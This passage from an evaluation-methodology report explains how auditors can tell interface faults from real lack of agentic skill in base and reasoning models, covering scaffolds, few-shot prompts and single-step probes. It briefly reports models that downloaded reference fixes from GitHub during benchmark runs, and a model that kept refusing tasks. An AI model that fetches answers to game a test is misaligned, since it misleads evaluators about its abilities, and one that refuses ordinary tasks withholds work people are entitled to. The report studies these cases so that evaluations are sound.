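Overthinking is a failure to expect from a model trained only to reason through problems in a single answer. It is hard to classify. Part of the low score is a false low, since choosing between attempts helps. However, Cuadron and colleagues suggest built-in support for tool calls and selective reinforcement learning as remedies. If a developer has to train the model to stop overthinking, the model lacked some of the skill that agent training supplies.

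### Faults in the test system

A model can score zero because the server running it is overloaded. Yu and colleagues ran models on shared servers, and when there were too many requests at once and the retries ran out, the server returned nothing. The test program then submitted whatever partial work existed, and the benchmark's tests rejected it like any other wrong fix. One model scored zero on an overloaded server and 0.347 on a clean rerun. These models were continuing recorded runs, but an overloaded server could also cause a zero in an unadapted run.

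Restarting the job would not necessarily have corrected the score. A program that skips tasks with an existing answer file treats an empty answer as finished work, so Yu and colleagues delete empty answers from overloaded periods before resuming. They also keep certain compiled files when they reset a repository between attempts, because Python can't import the package under test without them. They record fixes that failed the tests separately from cases where the tests failed to run.

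Settings need checking too. The UK AI Security Institute set all the reasoning models it tested to high effort, but found that two of them produced hardly any reasoning. A low score from a run with so little reasoning is poor evidence about the model as its developer describes it.

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that benchmark scores reflect artefacts of the test environment as well as the capability under test, and that benchmarks can overestimate or underestimate progress. An auditor can use two controls to catch many of the faults that lower scores. The first is to send a known correct fix through the whole system and confirm that it passes. Yu and colleagues do something similar when they replay a recorded successful edit before scoring any model. The second, which METR recommends, is to run a reference model through the same procedure and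 check that its score is about as expected. If a model with a known score of 60% also gets zero, the fault is almost certainly in the system.

### The o1-preview evaluation of 2024

METR found that a low first score was limited evidence when it tested o1-preview, an early reasoning model, in late August and early September 2024. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) describes large-scale reinforcement learning that taught the o1 models to reason at length before answering. They are an imperfect stand-in for a model trained without agent environments, because their training may have included some tool use. But they were strong at reasoning and weak at taking actions, which is what a developer of such a model hopes for.

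*A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) reports that, in basic scaffolds, o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini were poor at using tools and responding to feedback, although they wrote good code in a single step and made coherent plans. In improved scaffolds, where they advised other agents, their performance matched that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best public model.

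METR reported that the models did not outperform the best public model it had evaluated, but that it could not confidently set an upper bound on their capabilities. A little work on the scaffold had already raised the scores substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

The improved score came from a combined system in which o1-preview gave advice and another agent acted on it, so it doesn't show that o1-preview was a good agent by itself. But users with API access can build the same combination. The models are long out of date, but it still matters that experienced evaluators, working directly with them, could not establish that a low score was the upper limit of the models' ability.

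### Telling an interface fault from a lack of skill

Trajectories usually contain evidence that the score omits. METR's guidelines divide failures into three classes. A spurious failure has little to do with underlying capability, and a small fix removes it on nearly every kind of task. A real failure has no obvious fix. A tradeoff has an easy fix for the current task, but the fix may hurt performance on others. METR's example is a model that checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. Telling it to hurry would help on that task but hurt on tasks that need such care, so much of what Cuadron and colleagues call overthinking is probably a tradeoff.

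Failures caused by bugs are always spurious. METR gives two practical signs that a failure caused by a model's habits is spurious too. An attentive person with no special knowledge of the subject can spot and correct it, and it keeps recurring in the same direction. For instance, if a model always assumes a human will finish the job, a line in the prompt may remove that habit. But no single instruction will fix a model that sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates how long its plans will take.

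An auditor with thousands of trajectories can start with simple counts. The UK AI Security Institute plotted the length of every transcript, which revealed the model that kept refusing. It then measured how often each model called a tool and searched for common refusal phrases. These checks take little effort and find the runs in which the model barely acted. Someone then has to read a sample of the failed runs and identify the most important mistake in each.

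METR classed 51% of GPT-4o's 152 failures as spurious, 45% as real and 4% as tradeoffs. To test part of this classification, it took ten failed runs in which the model had suddenly jumped to an unsupported conclusion, returned each to that point, and sampled new actions until one avoided the mistake. Four of the ten runs then succeeded. This is better evidence than a label because it shows what happens when the supposed fault is removed.

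An auditor shouldn't count every spurious failure as a success, although METR's guidelines permit it. Suppose a model solves 10% of its tasks and half of its failures look spurious. Counting all of those as successes gives a score of 55%, while counting four in ten gives 28%. The four-in-ten figure comes from ten runs, which are far too few to establish the proportion, and METR picked them from tasks where spurious failures were likely. Even so, the range is more informative than either the 10% or the 55% alone. METR's *Autonomy evals guide* warns that misclassified failures can push an estimate in either direction. METR also describes its guidelines as reasoned guesses and has not confirmed by experiment that the three classes are natural ones.

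METR counts too little fine-tuning for agency among the causes of spurious failure, but an agent-free model lacks that fine-tuning by design. Whether the auditor should correct for it depends on the claim under test. If the claim is that the model is weak as shipped, the failure counts. If the claim covers the best prompting and scaffolding, the auditor should correct whatever a prompt or scaffold can fix. The auditor needs to remove failures that only training can fix only if the claim covers people who can train the model further.

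A failure points to a real lack of agentic skill when the model's action was valid, the tool worked, the result was in the context and easy to read, and there was budget left, but the model still did the wrong thing. On the SymPy bug, for example, it might rerun the expression, get the same crash about `kern`, and report that the fix works. METR's list of real failures also includes losing track of the goal and struggling to use information from earlier in the run. When a model keeps repeating an action, the interface is at least partly at fault if the scaffold keeps returning the same uninformative error. If the output clearly shows what went wrong and the model repeats the command anyway, the model isn't using feedback.

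Even a real failure may not be an agentic one, since the model may not understand the code. An auditor can check by giving it the bug report and the relevant file as an ordinary question. If it writes a correct fix there but can't reach one in the scaffold, it lacks skill at searching, checking or keeping track of its work. If it fails both ways, the task provides little evidence about whether the model is a weak agent in particular.

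Early failures also hide later ones. A run that ends on a malformed action at step 3 doesn't show how the model would have handled step 30. In METR's experiment, half of the runs that still failed after the correction failed because the model got stuck repeating actions. An auditor therefore has to rerun the tasks after each fix and classify the failures again.

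## Few-shot prompts and scaffolds fitted to the model

An auditor can fix many interface failures without changing the model's weights, by putting examples of agent steps into its context and adjusting the scaffold to the way the model tends to respond. Unlike an unadapted run, a run with these changes tests whether the model stays weak even with good prompting and scaffolding. Its score is harder to interpret, because some of the performance may come from the examples and the scaffold.

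### ReAct and its written examples

In few-shot agent prompting, a few written examples can be enough to make a language model act as an agent. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) showed this in *ReAct* with PaLM-540B, a large Google model, without changing its weights. They solved a few tasks by hand and recorded the steps as thoughts, actions and observations. They then put one to six of these records before a new task, and the model continued in the same pattern.

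On ALFWorld, a text game about finding and moving objects in a simulated house, the model saw two examples before each game. It won 57% of games on average over six sets of examples, and 71% with the best set. An agent trained on 100,000 expert runs for each type of task won 37% at best. On WebShop, a simulated online store, the model succeeded on 40.0% of tasks after seeing one example, compared with 29.1% for a model trained on about 1,000 human runs and 59.6% for human experts. So a model can have usable agentic skill without being deliberately trained for it, at least on short, simple tasks.

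The model did less well at searching for facts. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from at least two Wikipedia passages, it got 27.4% right with a search tool and 29.4% by reasoning from memory. In some failed runs it kept repeating the same thoughts and actions. With smaller PaLM models, of 8 and 62 billion parameters, prompting for both reasoning and searching was the worst of the four methods Yao and colleagues compared. They attributed this to the difficulty of learning both reasoning and acting from examples in the context. A small model can therefore fail a few-shot test despite having skill that training would bring out.

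The examples may also give the model more than a pattern to follow. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024) repeated the ALFWorld test with GPT-4, Claude Opus and two versions of GPT-3.5. The game has six types of task, and Yao and colleagues had always chosen examples of the same type as the new task. With examples chosen this way, the four models won between 23% and 57% of games. With both examples from a different type, they won between 0% and 7%, although the house and the available commands were the same.

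The content of the thoughts mattered less. When Verma and colleagues replaced them with a stock phrase unrelated to the task, Claude Opus fell from 56.6% to 30%, but the three OpenAI models did about as well as before or better. The GPT-4 and Claude figures are rough because they come from only 60 games each. Verma and colleagues conclude that the models were mostly imitating the examples. An auditor may therefore underestimate a model's skill if the examples match the task poorly, and overestimate it if they match closely.

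### Turning an agent run into text to continue

Evaluators already use worked examples to test base models on ordinary questions. In *APTBench*, Qin and colleagues put three examples before most questions because base models often ignore formatting instructions. Such examples close only part of the gap to a post-trained model. In *PostTrainBench*, whose tests include science questions and mathematics, base models averaged 7.5 without examples and 18.1 with them, while the official instruction-tuned versions averaged 51.1.

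ASAP (Agent Scaffold Adaptation for Pretraining Evaluation) extends the idea to complete agent runs. Qin and colleagues designed it around a base model's existing ability to continue a document. It uses no chat template or system prompt, and presents the whole run as one text that the model keeps extending.

Each step has a heading for the model's thinking, followed by a command between two tags. When the model closes the command, the scaffold stops it, runs the command, adds the output between another pair of tags and lets the model continue. For the SymPy bug, part of the text might look like this invented transcript:

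```
    ## Thinking
    The report names kernS. I need to find where it is defined.

    <bash>
    grep -rn "def kernS" sympy/
    </bash>

    <observation>
    sympy/core/sympify.py:486:def kernS(s):
    </observation>

    ## Thinking
    I will read the function and look for a path that never sets kern.

    <bash>
    sed -n '486,560p' sympy/core/sympify.py
    </bash>
```

The search for `kernS` comes from another model's run. The model under test continues from the search result and writes the thought about `kern` and the command that prints the function.

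ASAP supplies the opening steps of each task because a base model has not learned to start work from a task statement alone. For each task, Qin and colleagues took the first three steps of a run by an instruction-tuned model (Kimi K2.5, GLM-5.2 or MiniMax M2.7) and gave them to every model under test. These steps may list the repository's folders or open a relevant file, but the researchers checked that they did not contain the fix.

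The scaffold also rejects a submission if the model hasn't edited any source file, and adds a line saying that the model should edit at least one. If the model repeats an action, the scaffold skips the repeat and suggests trying a different approach. Each hint appears at most once per run, and the run ends if the model makes the same mistake again. The scaffold never proposes a particular command or edit.

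No weights change at any point, so whatever skill a run shows was either in the model or in the borrowed steps.

### Results for six base models

Qin and colleagues ran six open base models eight times on each task. They patched ASAP into existing scaffolds, including SWE-agent and OpenHands for SWE-bench Verified. The last column for each scaffold shows how many of the 500 tasks each model solved in all eight runs.

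| Base model | SWE-agent pass@1 | SWE-agent pass@8 | Solved in all 8 | OpenHands pass@1 | OpenHands pass@8 | Solved in all 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 37.70% | 59.40% | 82 | 37.52% | 60.80% | 70 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base | 34.23% | 56.20% | 67 | 39.23% | 61.80% | 69 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base | 21.85% | 46.60% | 16 | 32.95% | 55.40% | 51 |
| GLM-4.5-Base | 15.97% | 41.40% | 4 | 19.73% | 44.80% | 11 |
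| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 7.38% | 24.20% | 0 | 4.00% | 14.40% | 0 |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B-Base | 7.12% | 23.00% | 0 | 4.67% | 18.20% | 0 |

No model scored zero on the other two benchmarks either. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, pass@1 ranged from 12.50% to 26.69% and pass@8 from 20.22% to 44.94%. The number of tasks a model solved on every attempt ranged from 4 to 11. On BrowseComp-Plus, pass@1 ranged from 14.64% to 29.44% and pass@8 from 30.72% to 46.51%, and the number of tasks a model solved on every attempt ranged from 20 to 125.

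These scores don't show how well a model trained without agent runs would do, because the models' developers may have included such runs in mid-training. In the team's own model, checkpoints from before agent runs entered the data scored much lower than later ones. The results also don't show how much ASAP would help a model that scores zero in an unadapted run. The only model tested both here and in the unadapted runs by Yu and colleagues is Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, which was the only one that didn't score zero in those runs. It scored 20.2% in their set-up and 34.23% with ASAP and SWE-agent.

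Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base can solve some tasks occasionally but not reliably. With SWE-agent, it succeeded in about 295 of its 4,000 runs. Those successes covered 121 different tasks, which it solved an average of two or three times in eight attempts. MiMo-V2.5-Base solved 297 tasks at least once and averaged about five successes on each. The results for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base support the claim that it can't be relied on to fix bugs unattended much better than the claim that it can't do these tasks, which is false for 121 of them. Even the first claim may not apply to other kinds of work, since the same model solved 29 BrowseComp-Plus tasks in all eight runs.

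ASAP's scores are not upper limits. Qin and colleagues limited the hints to one per problem so that trivial breakdowns wouldn't dominate the results and the model would still have to solve the task itself. Getting the highest possible score would take more intervention. In the 300 SWE-agent runs they examined, MiMo-V2.5-Base submitted no edit about a third of the time, often after a long or repetitive search. The edits it did submit were correct 63.3% of the time. If a better scaffold could get it to edit in every run with the same accuracy, its score on those tasks would rise from 42% to 63%. That is probably too optimistic, because the tasks on which it got stuck are likely to be harder. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base would gain less, from 33% to 44%, because it edits more readily but is right less often.

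### How format and borrowed steps change the score

Qin and colleagues measured the effect of each choice on a random sample of 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with three runs per task in SWE-agent. Markdown is a light way to mark headings in plain text, and XML puts named tags around each part. JSON is a strict data format in which one misplaced quotation mark can make the whole message unreadable.

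| Format | Borrowed steps | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base pass@1 | MiMo-V2.5-Base pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 3 | 4.33% | 14.67% |
| Markdown | 3 | 21.67% | 30.67% |
| XML | 3 | 27.00% | 38.00% |
| Markdown and XML | 3 | 33.00% | 42.00% |
| Markdown and XML | 1 | 27.67% | 32.00% |
| Markdown and XML | 0 | 24.00% | 28.00% |

An auditor who used only JSON would have measured 4.33% for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base and might have called it a very weak agent. With the same weights, tasks and borrowed steps, the model scored nearly eight times as high in a format that suited it better. Format can also distort comparisons between models. MiMo-V2.5-Base scored more than three times as high as the Qwen model in JSON, but only about 1.3 times as high in the combined format.

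The borrowed steps matter less than the move away from JSON, but they account for 9 of the Qwen model's 33 points and 14 of MiMo's 42. With 100 tasks, smaller differences, such as the one between zero and one borrowed step for Qwen, could be due to chance.

### Whether the borrowed steps solve the task

The main objection to ASAP is that the model under test gets part of the solution from a better agent. The borrowed steps show how to write a command, which is help any user could supply, but they come from a run on the same task, so they may also show the model where to look. If the better agent has already found `kernS` and printed the function, the model only has to notice that `kern` has no value and write the edit. The better agent would then have done the repository search, which is one of the skills an agent-free model might lack.

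Qin and colleagues limited the openings to three steps because some longer ones began to reveal parts of the reference fix. They also had a different model, GLM-5.3-Flash, produce a second set of openings for the 100 sampled tasks. No score moved by more than 3 points, so the result doesn't depend on one particular set of runs. However, both sets came from capable agents working on the same tasks, so this check can't separate help with the format from help with the search.

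They also looked for models that fetched answers from the internet. Only 0.6% of 24,000 runs tried to use the network, and 0.07% seemed to be looking for the reference fix. An auditor shouldn't expect rates this low from a model that has had post-training. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, a study of scaffolds, which it calls harnesses, Liu and Han (2026) gave DeepSeek and Qwen models web access in early runs and found that 71% of attempts downloaded the original fix from GitHub. They discarded those runs and cut off network access. An auditor should do the same before testing anything else.

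To find out what the borrowed steps contribute, an auditor can vary them:

- Steps from an unrelated task in another repository show the format without any directions.
- Generic commands, such as listing the main folder and printing the README, can run afresh in the task's own repository. They show the format and real output, but don't pick out a relevant file.
- The original steps with every thought replaced by a neutral phrase, as in the test by Verma and colleagues, keep the directions but remove the borrowed reasoning.

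Suppose a model solves 12% of tasks with no borrowed steps and 30% with ASAP's usual three. If it solves 27% with generic commands, it mostly needed to see the format, whereas 14% would mean it mostly needed directions. A low score with steps from unrelated tasks is harder to interpret on its own. The model may have relied on directions, or the example may have misled it, since the ALFWorld results show that a mismatched example can ruin a model's performance. The generic commands help to tell these apart because they come from the right repository.

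The auditor can also reuse existing runs to compare tasks where the borrowed opening already displays a file that the correct fix changes with tasks where it doesn't. If nearly all the gain over runs without borrowed steps occurs in the first group, much of it probably comes from the opening showing the model where to look.

The score with generic opening steps is the better test of the model itself, because anyone can write one generic example and reuse it for every task. Steps tailored to each task require a person's time or another agent, and someone who has a better agent has little reason to hand the task over after three steps. The score with tailored steps measures what the model can do with some help.

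### How much the choice of scaffold matters

Qwen3.5-9B-Base solved 21.85% of tasks with SWE-agent and 32.95% with OpenHands, and the number it solved in all eight runs rose from 16 to 51. The gap is too large to be chance, given eight runs on each of 500 tasks. The format and borrowed steps followed the same method in both scaffolds, so an auditor who fitted those carefully but tried only SWE-agent would still have measured a score about a third lower. OpenHands didn't help every model. MiMo-V2.5-Base scored about the same in both scaffolds, and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base fell from 7.38% to 4.00%. The stronger models stayed well ahead of the weaker ones in both, so the choice of scaffold affects a model's exact score more than its rough standing.

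For models that already work as agents, choosing between two well-made scaffolds often makes little difference. Liu and Han ran seven such models in three widely used scaffolds, and repeated many of the runs unchanged to measure how much scores vary by chance. On 45 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of 13% of tasks in the median case, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. On a larger set of easier tasks, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons.

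Both exceptions involved the scaffold OpenCode. On the larger set, it scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds with Qwen3.8-27B, because replies hit a length limit and OpenCode didn't let the model continue them. On the hard tasks, it scored 14 points above the simpler mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

Other work reports bigger gaps. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standardised scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold. On the office-style workflows of *PolyWorkBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 ranged from 69.8% to 92.3% across four scaffolds, while GLM-5.1 varied by less than one point. Liu and Han caution that most published gaps come from single runs, and that some of the scaffolds weren't properly connected to the benchmark. In one study they cite, a scaffold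 scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one.

The largest of these gains came from fixing something broken, and switching between two working scaffolds usually helped much less. An agent-free model is more likely to need such fixes, because the popular scaffolds are designed for models trained to call tools. Direct evidence that weaker models depend more on the scaffold is mixed. *Harness-Bench* (2026) tested models on seven scaffolds and found that weaker models' results varied more across scaffolds on one measure of success (a correlation of −0.73), but not on the share of tasks with full credit (+0.16).

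Scaffolds can also change which model looks best. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely rankings of the same models on the same tasks agree across different scaffolds. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the results ranged from 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 on one about reproducing scientific results. The paper recommends testing several scaffolds when the aim is to evaluate the model, and reporting how much the conclusions change between them.

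### Changes for a reasoning model

An agent-free reasoning model can usually follow instructions, so ASAP's fixes for base models' problems may not suit it. Qin and colleagues used ASAP only on base models and ran post-trained models in the ordinary SWE-agent scaffold. Adapting ASAP to a reasoning model therefore goes beyond what they tested, and the auditor has to test whether the adaptation works.

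The model's own chat template is a sensible place to start. Instructions can then do much of what the borrowed steps did by describing the command format, telling the model to run one command and wait for its output, and asking it to test its edit before submitting. The auditor should try several formats again, because a reasoning model may handle JSON well if its post-training included structured answers. If the model keeps answering conversationally and plain text completion is available, ASAP's continuous log is also worth trying.

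ASAP allows 2,048 tokens per step for thinking and action together, and 30 steps per run. A reasoning model needs a much higher limit per step. The auditor also has to decide whether earlier reasoning stays in the context. Keeping it preserves the plan but uses up space, and dropping it may leave the model without a record of why it ran a command.

An auditor should test instructions with and without examples. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested GPT-4o and two Claude models on 15 customer-service tasks in four scaffolds. ReAct, which worked well for PaLM, was the worst scaffold for all three models. Switching scaffolds changed a model's result by up to four tasks. Chance alone could account for about two, so the figures are only suggestive, but they support testing both ways.

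If the model still drifts off task or loops, the scaffold can take over some of the control. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) describes an automatically adapted scaffold that gives a small model a fixed plan, fewer tools and a check that stops it from looping. The scaffold then does part of the planning. Success with such a scaffold is still evidence against the claim that the model is weak under the best scaffolding, as long as one plan works for a whole class of tasks. If someone has to write a new plan for every task, that person is doing part of the agent's work.

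### Searching over prompts and scaffolds

If an auditor tries several scaffolds and reports the best score, some of the improvement will be luck. Suppose the auditor tries 60 equally good scaffolds, each with a one-in-five chance of solving any given task. On a set of 50 tasks, the highest-scoring scaffold will typically solve about a third. The auditor therefore needs one set of tasks for developing scaffolds and another for scoring them.

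The split has to keep related tasks together. *Harness-Bench* does this for tasks that share a grading template. For SWE-bench Verified, an auditor could put each repository entirely on one side, so that advice in the prompt about SymPy's folders can't raise the score on another SymPy bug. Worked examples must also come from the development side. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* cites a report that the official few-shot agent of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, loads examples that overlap with its test set.

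Before changing anything, the auditor should run the standard scaffold several times on the development tasks. This gives a starting score and shows how much it varies by chance. Liu and Han estimate that a comparison on 45 tasks detects a difference of a dozen points only about half the time, while one on 445 tasks detects a difference of about 5 points four times in five. A small development set is enough to find major repairs, such as a readable command format, but not to tell whether one wording of the instructions is slightly better than another.

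In each round of the search, the auditor reads failed runs, finds a recurring mistake, changes the prompt or scaffold, and runs the development tasks again. An AI agent can now do much of this. In *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026), Claude Code rewrote the scaffold around a model with frozen weights. Before each proposal, it could inspect the code, scores and full records of all earlier attempts. A typical search tried about 60 scaffolds over 20 rounds, and the agent never saw the test results.

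On Terminal-Bench 2, the method found a scaffold that outperformed every other reported scaffold for Claude Haiku 4.5. On three text-classification tasks, which were not agent tasks, it raised another model's average test accuracy to 48.6%, compared with 27.4% without examples and 40.8% with as many examples as possible. On those classification tasks, the median scaffold reached 50.0% when the searching agent could read records of earlier runs, but 34.6% when it saw only code and scores. A human auditor probably gains just as much from reading failed runs.

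Lee and colleagues also compared their search with independent proposals that used the same number of evaluations. An auditor needs a similar control for compute. A scaffold that makes four attempts and submits the most promising one should be compared with a simpler scaffold that also gets four attempts.

Gains on development tasks may not last. *SoL-Pi* (2026), which describes another automated search, cites work that found limited gains on held-out tasks and warned of overstated improvements when the two sets overlap. One way to measure this is to save the best scaffold at several levels of effort, leave the held-out tasks alone until the search is over, and then score all the saved versions at once. An invented record might look like this:

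| Hours of work | Best score on development tasks | Same scaffold on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard scaffold) | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 15% | 13% |
| 20 | 24% | 19% |
| 80 | 30% | 20% |

In this example, the last 60 hours added 6 points on the development tasks but only 1 on the held-out tasks, so most of that work fitted the scaffold to the development tasks. The auditor should report the held-out scores along with the effort it took to reach them. If the auditor improves the scaffold after seeing those scores, the next round needs new held-out tasks.

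The log should also include the changes that failed. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a summary of its own practice, covers choosing a suitable baseline, running a pilot study, guarding against data leakage, and reporting both positive and negative results. Without the failures, a reader can't tell whether a model didn't improve after 80 hours of varied attempts or was only given minor rewordings of the same prompt.

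AISI also uses elicitation to represent people with different levels of skill, knowledge and computing power. An auditor can do the same by setting a budget for each kind of user in the developer's claim. A hobbyist might have a weekend and one public scaffold, while a well-funded group could have several engineers, an automated search and thousands of runs. If the model solves 13% of held-out tasks after five hours' work and 20% after 80, the developer has to show that its claim holds with a success rate of 13% for the hobbyist and at least 20% for the group.

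## Tests at single steps of a recorded agent run

Early failures in a run hide later ones, so an auditor may want to start a test in the middle. The auditor takes a run in which a strong agent succeeded, cuts it at a chosen step, and gives the tested model everything up to that point. The auditor then examines how the model handles the next action.

For the SymPy bug, the auditor could cut the run just after the agent has printed `kernS`. The context then contains the bug report, the search command, its result and the text of the function. The auditor can measure how probable the agent's next edit is under the model, offer the model that edit alongside three that don't work, or let the model write its own edit. ASAP supplies only a few opening steps, but the recorded steps here can cover most of the job. They also show the command format many times, so the test can produce informative scores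 even for base models that score zero when they start from the task statement.

### The coverage principle

The case for such tests is that later reinforcement learning has nothing to strengthen unless the model occasionally succeeds. If training makes eight attempts at each problem, a model that succeeds once in 20 attempts will solve about a third of the problems at least once, while a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts will solve fewer than one problem in 1,000.

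Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, give this idea a precise form. Let p(y|x) be the probability that a good reference source gives answer y to problem x, and q(y|x) the probability that the model does. Their coverage profile is

Cov_N = P[ p(y|x) / q(y|x) ≥ N ], with y drawn from the reference

This metric is the share of the reference agent's answers that the model writes at least N times less often than the reference does. Lower is better. If a competent reference agent writes a certain fix in 20% of its attempts and the model writes it in 0.1%, the ratio is 200, so the fix counts as missing for N = 100 but not for N = 1,000.

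Chen and colleagues prove that a good coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling, which makes N attempts and keeps the best. For reinforcement learning, they say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary. The principle in their title is that pretraining a model to predict the next token tends to produce good coverage of whatever the training text covers. The text therefore has to contain good answers to the task at a reasonable rate. An auditor of an agent-free model doesn't know whether ordinary text does that for agent tasks, so the theorem can't settle the matter in advance.

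Yu and colleagues apply the idea to agents. In their view, a promising base model already assigns some probability to the behavior that post-training may later select, and a test should measure that probability. This view fits reinforcement learning better than imitation, because a model fine-tuned on another agent's trajectories doesn't have to produce any successes itself.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds new skill

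Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that, roughly, reinforcement learning only makes existing skill more reliable, so the probabilities in a base model limit what the training can achieve. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models caught up and overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

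Lucky guesses could explain such a result, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the GSM8K school mathematics problems it solved least often. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one attempt reached the answer by valid reasoning. They conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach, whereas distillation from a stronger teacher can add new ones. All their tasks called for a single answer, and they name multi-turn interaction with an environment as one way training might go beyond the solutions a model can already reach.

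*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite for training that presents problems in a planned order. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), Zhai, Shao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. They gave the starting model and the trained model 64 attempts each per question, with up to five searches per attempt. On 100 questions where the second search depends on the result of the first, the starting model solved 77 at least once and the trained model solved 81.

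That small gain is weak evidence for a general claim. The trained model gained five questions and lost one. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur more than one time in five. On mathematics problems without the tool, where Zhai and colleagues expected no effect, it gained three and lost three. Fine-tuning on 200 worked search runs reduced the number of solvable questions to 73, so imitation doesn't always expand what a model can do either.

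*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared agent-trained models with their starting models on four interactive benchmarks. The agent-trained models stayed ahead as the number of attempts grew. With few turns per run, the lead shrank or reversed.

Zhu and colleagues also offer an explanation that reconciles much of this. On Terminal-Bench, the starting model gave the trained model's individual actions nearly as high a probability as its own, but it gave complete successful runs a far lower probability than the trained model did. If a task needs 30 particular steps, a model that takes each one 70% of the time completes the whole run about once in 44,000 attempts. Pass@k would be close to zero at any k an auditor could practically use, even though the model can take every step. Testing single steps can detect this skill,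 which complete runs would miss.

### Finding the decisive step

Yu and colleagues collected successful runs by GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 on three coding benchmarks. These were SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks, and DeepSWE, which has newly written tasks in several programming languages. They replay each run in a fresh copy of the repository and run the task's tests to find the decisive step, the first at which the tests pass:

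T* = min { T ∈ C : V(P≤T) = 1 }

C is the set of steps that change code, P≤T is the combined change up to step T, and V is 1 if that change passes the tests and 0 otherwise. Suppose the agent's first edit to `kernS` gives `kern` a value on one path, but the expression still crashes. The agent's second edit gives `kern` a value on the remaining path, and the tests pass. The second edit is the decisive action, and the tested model's context ends just before it.

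Running the tests takes the most time, so the search limits the number of runs by testing a step in the middle and repeatedly halving the range. This finds the first step that passes only if the code keeps passing after later edits.

The tests confirm that the recorded action works at the decisive step, but they don't check the earlier steps. A competent agent can read files in many sensible orders, so matching the recorded order mostly measures how well the model imitates one agent's habits. But by the decisive step, the strong agent has already found the file and diagnosed the bug, and it may have written most of the fix. The remaining edit can be small, and the step doesn't test the model's ability to search a repository.

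### Bits per byte on the successful action

The cheapest of the three probes doesn't ask the model to write anything. It measures how probable the decisive action is under the model:

BPB = −(1/|B|) × Σ log₂ p(tⱼ | everything before tⱼ)

The sum is over the action's tokens, and |B| is the action's length in bytes. A token with probability 1/2 adds one bit, and a token with probability 1/16 adds four.

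In an invented example, an action consists only of the text `kern = None`, which is 11 bytes long. One model splits it into three tokens and gives `kern` a probability of 1/4, ` =` 1/2 and ` None` 1/16. These add 2, 1 and 4 bits, so the score is 7/11, or 0.64 bits per byte. Another model gives the same tokens probabilities of 1/16, 1/2 and 1/64, which add up to 11 bits, so its score is 1.00. The model with the lower score would write exactly this text about once in 128 attempts, and the other about once in 2,048. Dividing by bytes keeps the scores comparable when two models split text into tokens differently.

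Yu and colleagues exclude the tool call's brackets, quotation marks and fixed labels from the sum. These stay in the model's input, but the model isn't penalized for giving them low probability, which matters for a model without agent training. On all three sets of runs, excluding them brought the models' ranking closer to that of their post-trained versions.

Real actions are longer and mostly predictable from the context, so their scores are lower. On runs from SWE-bench Pro, Nemotron-3-Super-Base scored 0.100 bits per byte. At that rate, an action of 400 bytes carries 40 bits, and the model would write that exact text about once in a trillion attempts. Yet when it took over at the decisive step, it fixed 34.6% of the tasks within 32 attempts, because a bug usually has many acceptable fixes and each can be written in many ways. An auditor therefore can't calculate a model's chance of success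 from its bits per byte.

### Choosing and writing the action

Two edits can differ by a character and have almost the same probability, though one works and the other fails. The four-way choice tests whether the model can tell them apart. Yu and colleagues had other models propose actions at the decisive step, applied each one and kept those that failed the tests. The model sees the decisive action and three failed ones, labelled A to D, and its answer is the letter with the highest probability:

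answer = argmax over A, B, C, D of p(letter | context and options)

The score is the share of correct answers, and guessing would give 25%. Models often favor a particular letter, so the test presents each question's options in four rotated orders and averages the probability the model gives each action. The model may write up to 1,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers, and an auditor should keep this setting for a reasoning model.

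With reasoning allowed, the ten base models scored between 28.7% and 50.8% on questions from DeepSWE. Nemotron-3-Nano-Base scored lowest, but its post-trained version solves 38.8% of SWE-bench Verified. A model can therefore do little better than guessing on this test and still become a usable agent after post-training.

Yu and colleagues also tried picking whichever action had the lowest bits per byte when scored alone. On DeepSWE, this was right 26.9% of the time on average, barely above chance. Bits per byte does predict later agent scores, so it must reflect something broader than recognition of the correct fix. This probably includes familiarity with code, and may include familiarity with agents' writing style. An agent-free model could score badly because that style is unfamiliar, which a little fine-tuning would fix.

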